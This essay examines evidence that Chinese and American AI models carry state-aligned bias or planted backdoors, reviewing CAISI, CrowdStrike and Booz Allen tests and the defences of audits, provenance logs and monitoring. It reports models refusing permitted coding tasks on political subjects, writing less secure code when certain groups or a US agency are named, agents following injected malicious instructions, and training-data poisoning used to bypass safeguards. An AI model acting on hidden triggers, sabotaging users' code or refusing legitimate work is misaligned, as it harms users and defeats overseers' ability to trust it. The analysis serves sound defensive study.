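CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But the basic finding is credible. CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so the bias came from the models, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1 model, also found that the censorship persists when people run the model privately.

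CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI reported that the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures are not comparable with the September ones because CAISI had expanded its set of questions.

China's censorship rules explain these results at least as well as a secret plan would. The published regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines national unity. A model trained to satisfy these rules, partly on text that censors have filtered, will probably repeat official positions, especially in Chinese. A covert campaign to influence foreigners would make more sense in English, Spanish or Arabic, where Kimi K2 Thinking showed less bias. The bias affects foreign users either way,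 but the censorship rules are public and anyone can test a model for bias.

Some critics claim more than the tests support. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by a former State Department official who favours restricting Chinese models, states that CAISI has found closer alignment with Beijing in every new model, in both English and Mandarin. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking don't fit this claim. The model scored about the same in Chinese as an older DeepSeek model, and CAISI called it relatively uncensored in English. The article also reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek-R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states. If that is right, the problem extends beyond China's own affairs, although the model could have learned such claims from its training data.

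CAISI's later reports contain little about loyalty. CAISI (2026) measured only the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers security and safeguards, but has no section on political claims or hidden triggers. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on hacking ability.

CAISI has also found weaknesses that any attacker could use. In the 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Like the careless code in Huawei's base stations, this is a good reason to avoid a product but poor evidence that the product serves a particular state. Not every Chinese model has this weakness, since GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly available attacks of this kind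 that CAISI tried.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test for behaviour closer to a trigger. CrowdStrike, an American company that sells security products, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in how the client was described, for example "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and also gave the prompts to other models, including Western ones. The client's description was irrelevant to the task, so changing it should not have made the code less secure.

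CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned no client. The rate rose to 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

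Each variation produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Of 120 variations compared with the baseline, about six would pass the usual 5 percent test of statistical significance even if the client made no difference. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the pattern CrowdStrike describes, in which subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive repeatedly led to worse code.

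Another AI model graded the answers. A human checked 85 of them and found that the grader was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random grading errors would tend to hide a real difference, but the result could be misleading if the grader was more likely to wrongly flag programs that mentioned political subjects.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes it made a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. Users who are refused can go elsewhere, but they may not notice insecure code. In a more complex test, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur group but left its administration panel open to anyone. Its versions for a football fan club had much less serious flaws.

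CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that censorship training taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, which made it behave badly in unrelated ways when their names appeared. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause.

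A side effect explains the results better than sabotage does. Chinese intelligence would have a motive for sabotage, because it takes an interest in Tibetan and Uyghur groups, but vulnerable code would be a clumsy way to carry it out. About 73 percent of the programs for the Tibetan client were not vulnerable, a Chinese hacker would not know in advance which ones were vulnerable, and other hackers could exploit the same flaws.

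The pattern was often stronger in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a version of Llama, an American model, on R1's answers. A customer could therefore get the bias even in a model that was originally American.

### Booz Allen's test of code for the US government

In May 2026 Booz Allen, an American government contractor, tested whether Chinese models write worse code for the US government. Its report, *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), compares four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. In one task the models had to build an administration tool, either for an unspecified client or for a US government agency. Booz Allen also measured how often the models refused to build tools for American agencies working on subjects sensitive in China. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* gives the refusal rates for each model.

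| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals on China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Smaller increase | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Smaller increase | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The two smaller increases were 5 and 20 percent. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score overall, better than Claude's.

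Booz Allen's main report mentions more than 2,800 trials. In the technical appendix, Booz Allen gives a total of 3,389 but says it could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That is about 200 per model, spread over several tasks, two languages and many descriptions of the client. The main report doesn't state a margin of error, and the 5 percent increase could easily be noise. Qwen3-Coder's 130 percent increase is less likely to be noise, but somebody should repeat the test.

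The experiment also included a Chinese government agency as a client, but the main report gives no result for it. That result would help show whether Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for Americans in particular or for governments in general.

For the refusal test, Booz Allen matched most of the China-related tasks with similar ones about Russia. A model that refuses only the China-related version is probably responding to the subject rather than avoiding government work in general. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China-related version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases". This can't be right, because the same document lists their refusal rates as between 8 and 80 percent.

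Booz Allen says it saw no backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It still recommends banning Chinese models from American government work and critical infrastructure. It sells AI evaluation services, so it could benefit if its advice led to more testing.

Censorship training explains the refusals well, since some models cited Chinese law or official policy. It explains the insecure code less well, because a US federal agency is not a forbidden subject in China. Qwen3-Coder might have learned a negative association from hostile text about the American government, or it might be sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Chinese intelligence would benefit from flaws in American government software, which makes this result more worrying than CrowdStrike's. But a saboteur trying to avoid discovery would be unlikely to choose a trigger as obvious as "US government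 agency". Kimi K2.5's results also count against a general instruction to Chinese developers.

The evidence of intent would be stronger if the same unusual flaw kept appearing in code for American clients and outsiders would struggle to find or exploit it. Booz Allen instead describes a broader decline in security.

### American models

CAISI, CrowdStrike and Booz Allen used American models mainly for comparison. They asked about subjects that matter to Beijing, so a model could do well and still favour Washington. A comparable test of an American model might check whether it writes worse code for an Iranian ministry, or repeats misleading US government claims about a war. None of the three organisations reported such a test in its main findings. A Brazilian ministry choosing between Qwen and Claude would therefore learn much more from these tests about Qwen's political bias than about Claude's.

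In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, an American model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk is not a state, but users had not agreed to have the model check his views first. xAI said the behavior was unintended. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses Grok alongside CrowdStrike's results.

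American models may also absorb Chinese state messages without their developers intending it. Fortune (2026) describes a Nature paper on Chinese media in training data, which identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public dataset used to train models. According to Fortune, the evidence suggests that China's information controls may affect models built elsewhere, but doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94 percent on the company's own test of political even-handedness, which is reassuring, though the test wasn't independent.

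### The missing example of a planted backdoor

None of these studies shows a backdoor planted by a state in a deployed frontier model. Booz Allen and the Just Security article both argue for restrictions on Chinese models, and a known case would have strengthened their argument. Banerjee and Aarne's example of a real attack involves one person acting alone. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator got text into DeepSeek R1's training data that later helped users bypass its safeguards. So an outsider can tamper with a model without the developer's cooperation, and a government could presumably do the same.

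Most published tests were not designed to find hidden loyalties, so the lack of a public example is fairly weak evidence that none exists. Audits that use only a model's answers can miss a narrow hidden loyalty, much as nobody could tell from Dual EC's output whether someone held the secret number.

### Protecting a model from tampering

A developer can keep records of the data it used and where it came from, and a tamper-proof log of every change to the model. If someone later found a backdoor, investigators could use these to try to trace it to a particular dataset or employee. Inspecting the data beforehand is less reliable. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which a very small number of documents corrupted a model, and an inspector who read only a sample would probably miss them.

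Developers can also restrict who may alter the training data or the weights, for example by requiring two people to approve every change. This would make it harder for a hacker or a disloyal employee to tamper with a model, but it would do much less to stop the developer's home state, which could order the managers in charge to approve a change and keep it out of the log. At Crypto AG, the chief executives who knew the secret helped get the rigged designs accepted.

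Foreign customers therefore need auditors who are independent of both the developer and its home state. With access to the weights, auditors can study the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. In the ministry's case, they could look for signs that the model treats one country differently from similar ones before it ranks a report. These methods are immature, and Banerjee and Aarne describe all the defences they discuss as significantly underdeveloped. The auditors would also have to confirm that customers were using the model they had examined, a problem that also arose at Huawei's source-code review centre.

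Banerjee and Aarne want American intelligence agencies to test how well AI developers protect their systems. That could make tampering harder for China or Russia. But a foreign ministry might worry that the same agencies would learn how to get past those protections.

When nobody can be certain that a model is sound, a customer can also monitor it while it works and block suspicious actions. Monitoring works best for an agent that does something conspicuous, such as sending files to an unknown address. It would help much less with the ministry's model, because leaving out a report would not set off an alarm.

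The ministry would do better to have models from several countries rank the same thousand reports. If one model regularly left out reports about a particular country that the others selected, the analysts would know what to investigate. This costs more and works only if the models don't share a bias. Even models from rival countries may share one, because developers use overlapping public data and sometimes train one model on another's answers. According to the Just Security article, a White House official has said that Moonshot built Kimi K3 partly by training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5.

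### What customers can check for themselves

| Question | Open weights on the customer's computers | Online service |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model changed since the last test? | The customer can compare the files | The customer depends on the developer's word |
| Do other customers get the same model? | They can compare their files | They cannot easily tell |
| Can the customer keep its test questions secret? | Yes | No, the developer receives them |
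| Can an expert examine the internal calculations? | Yes | Only if the developer gives access |
| What data went into the model? | Only what the developer discloses | Only what the developer discloses |

CAISI's 2026 tests illustrate the difference. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models over the internet. For some tests, it used versions of the American models with certain safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers could not get. CAISI disclosed this and had a sensible reason, since the safeguards would have interfered with measuring the models' full abilities.

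Customers who have the weights can also retrain the model. This may remove refusals they have noticed, but it isn't guaranteed to remove a hidden behaviour that nobody has found.

Many customers use open-weight models through a cloud operator, which gives them fewer of these advantages. They have to trust the operator to run the published weights unchanged, and the operator may not have tested the model either. According to the Just Security article, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now says that models the company does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

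Kimi K3's licence requires any company that offers models as a service and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. The company's customers could read the public licence and test the downloaded weights without ever learning what the company had promised Moonshot.
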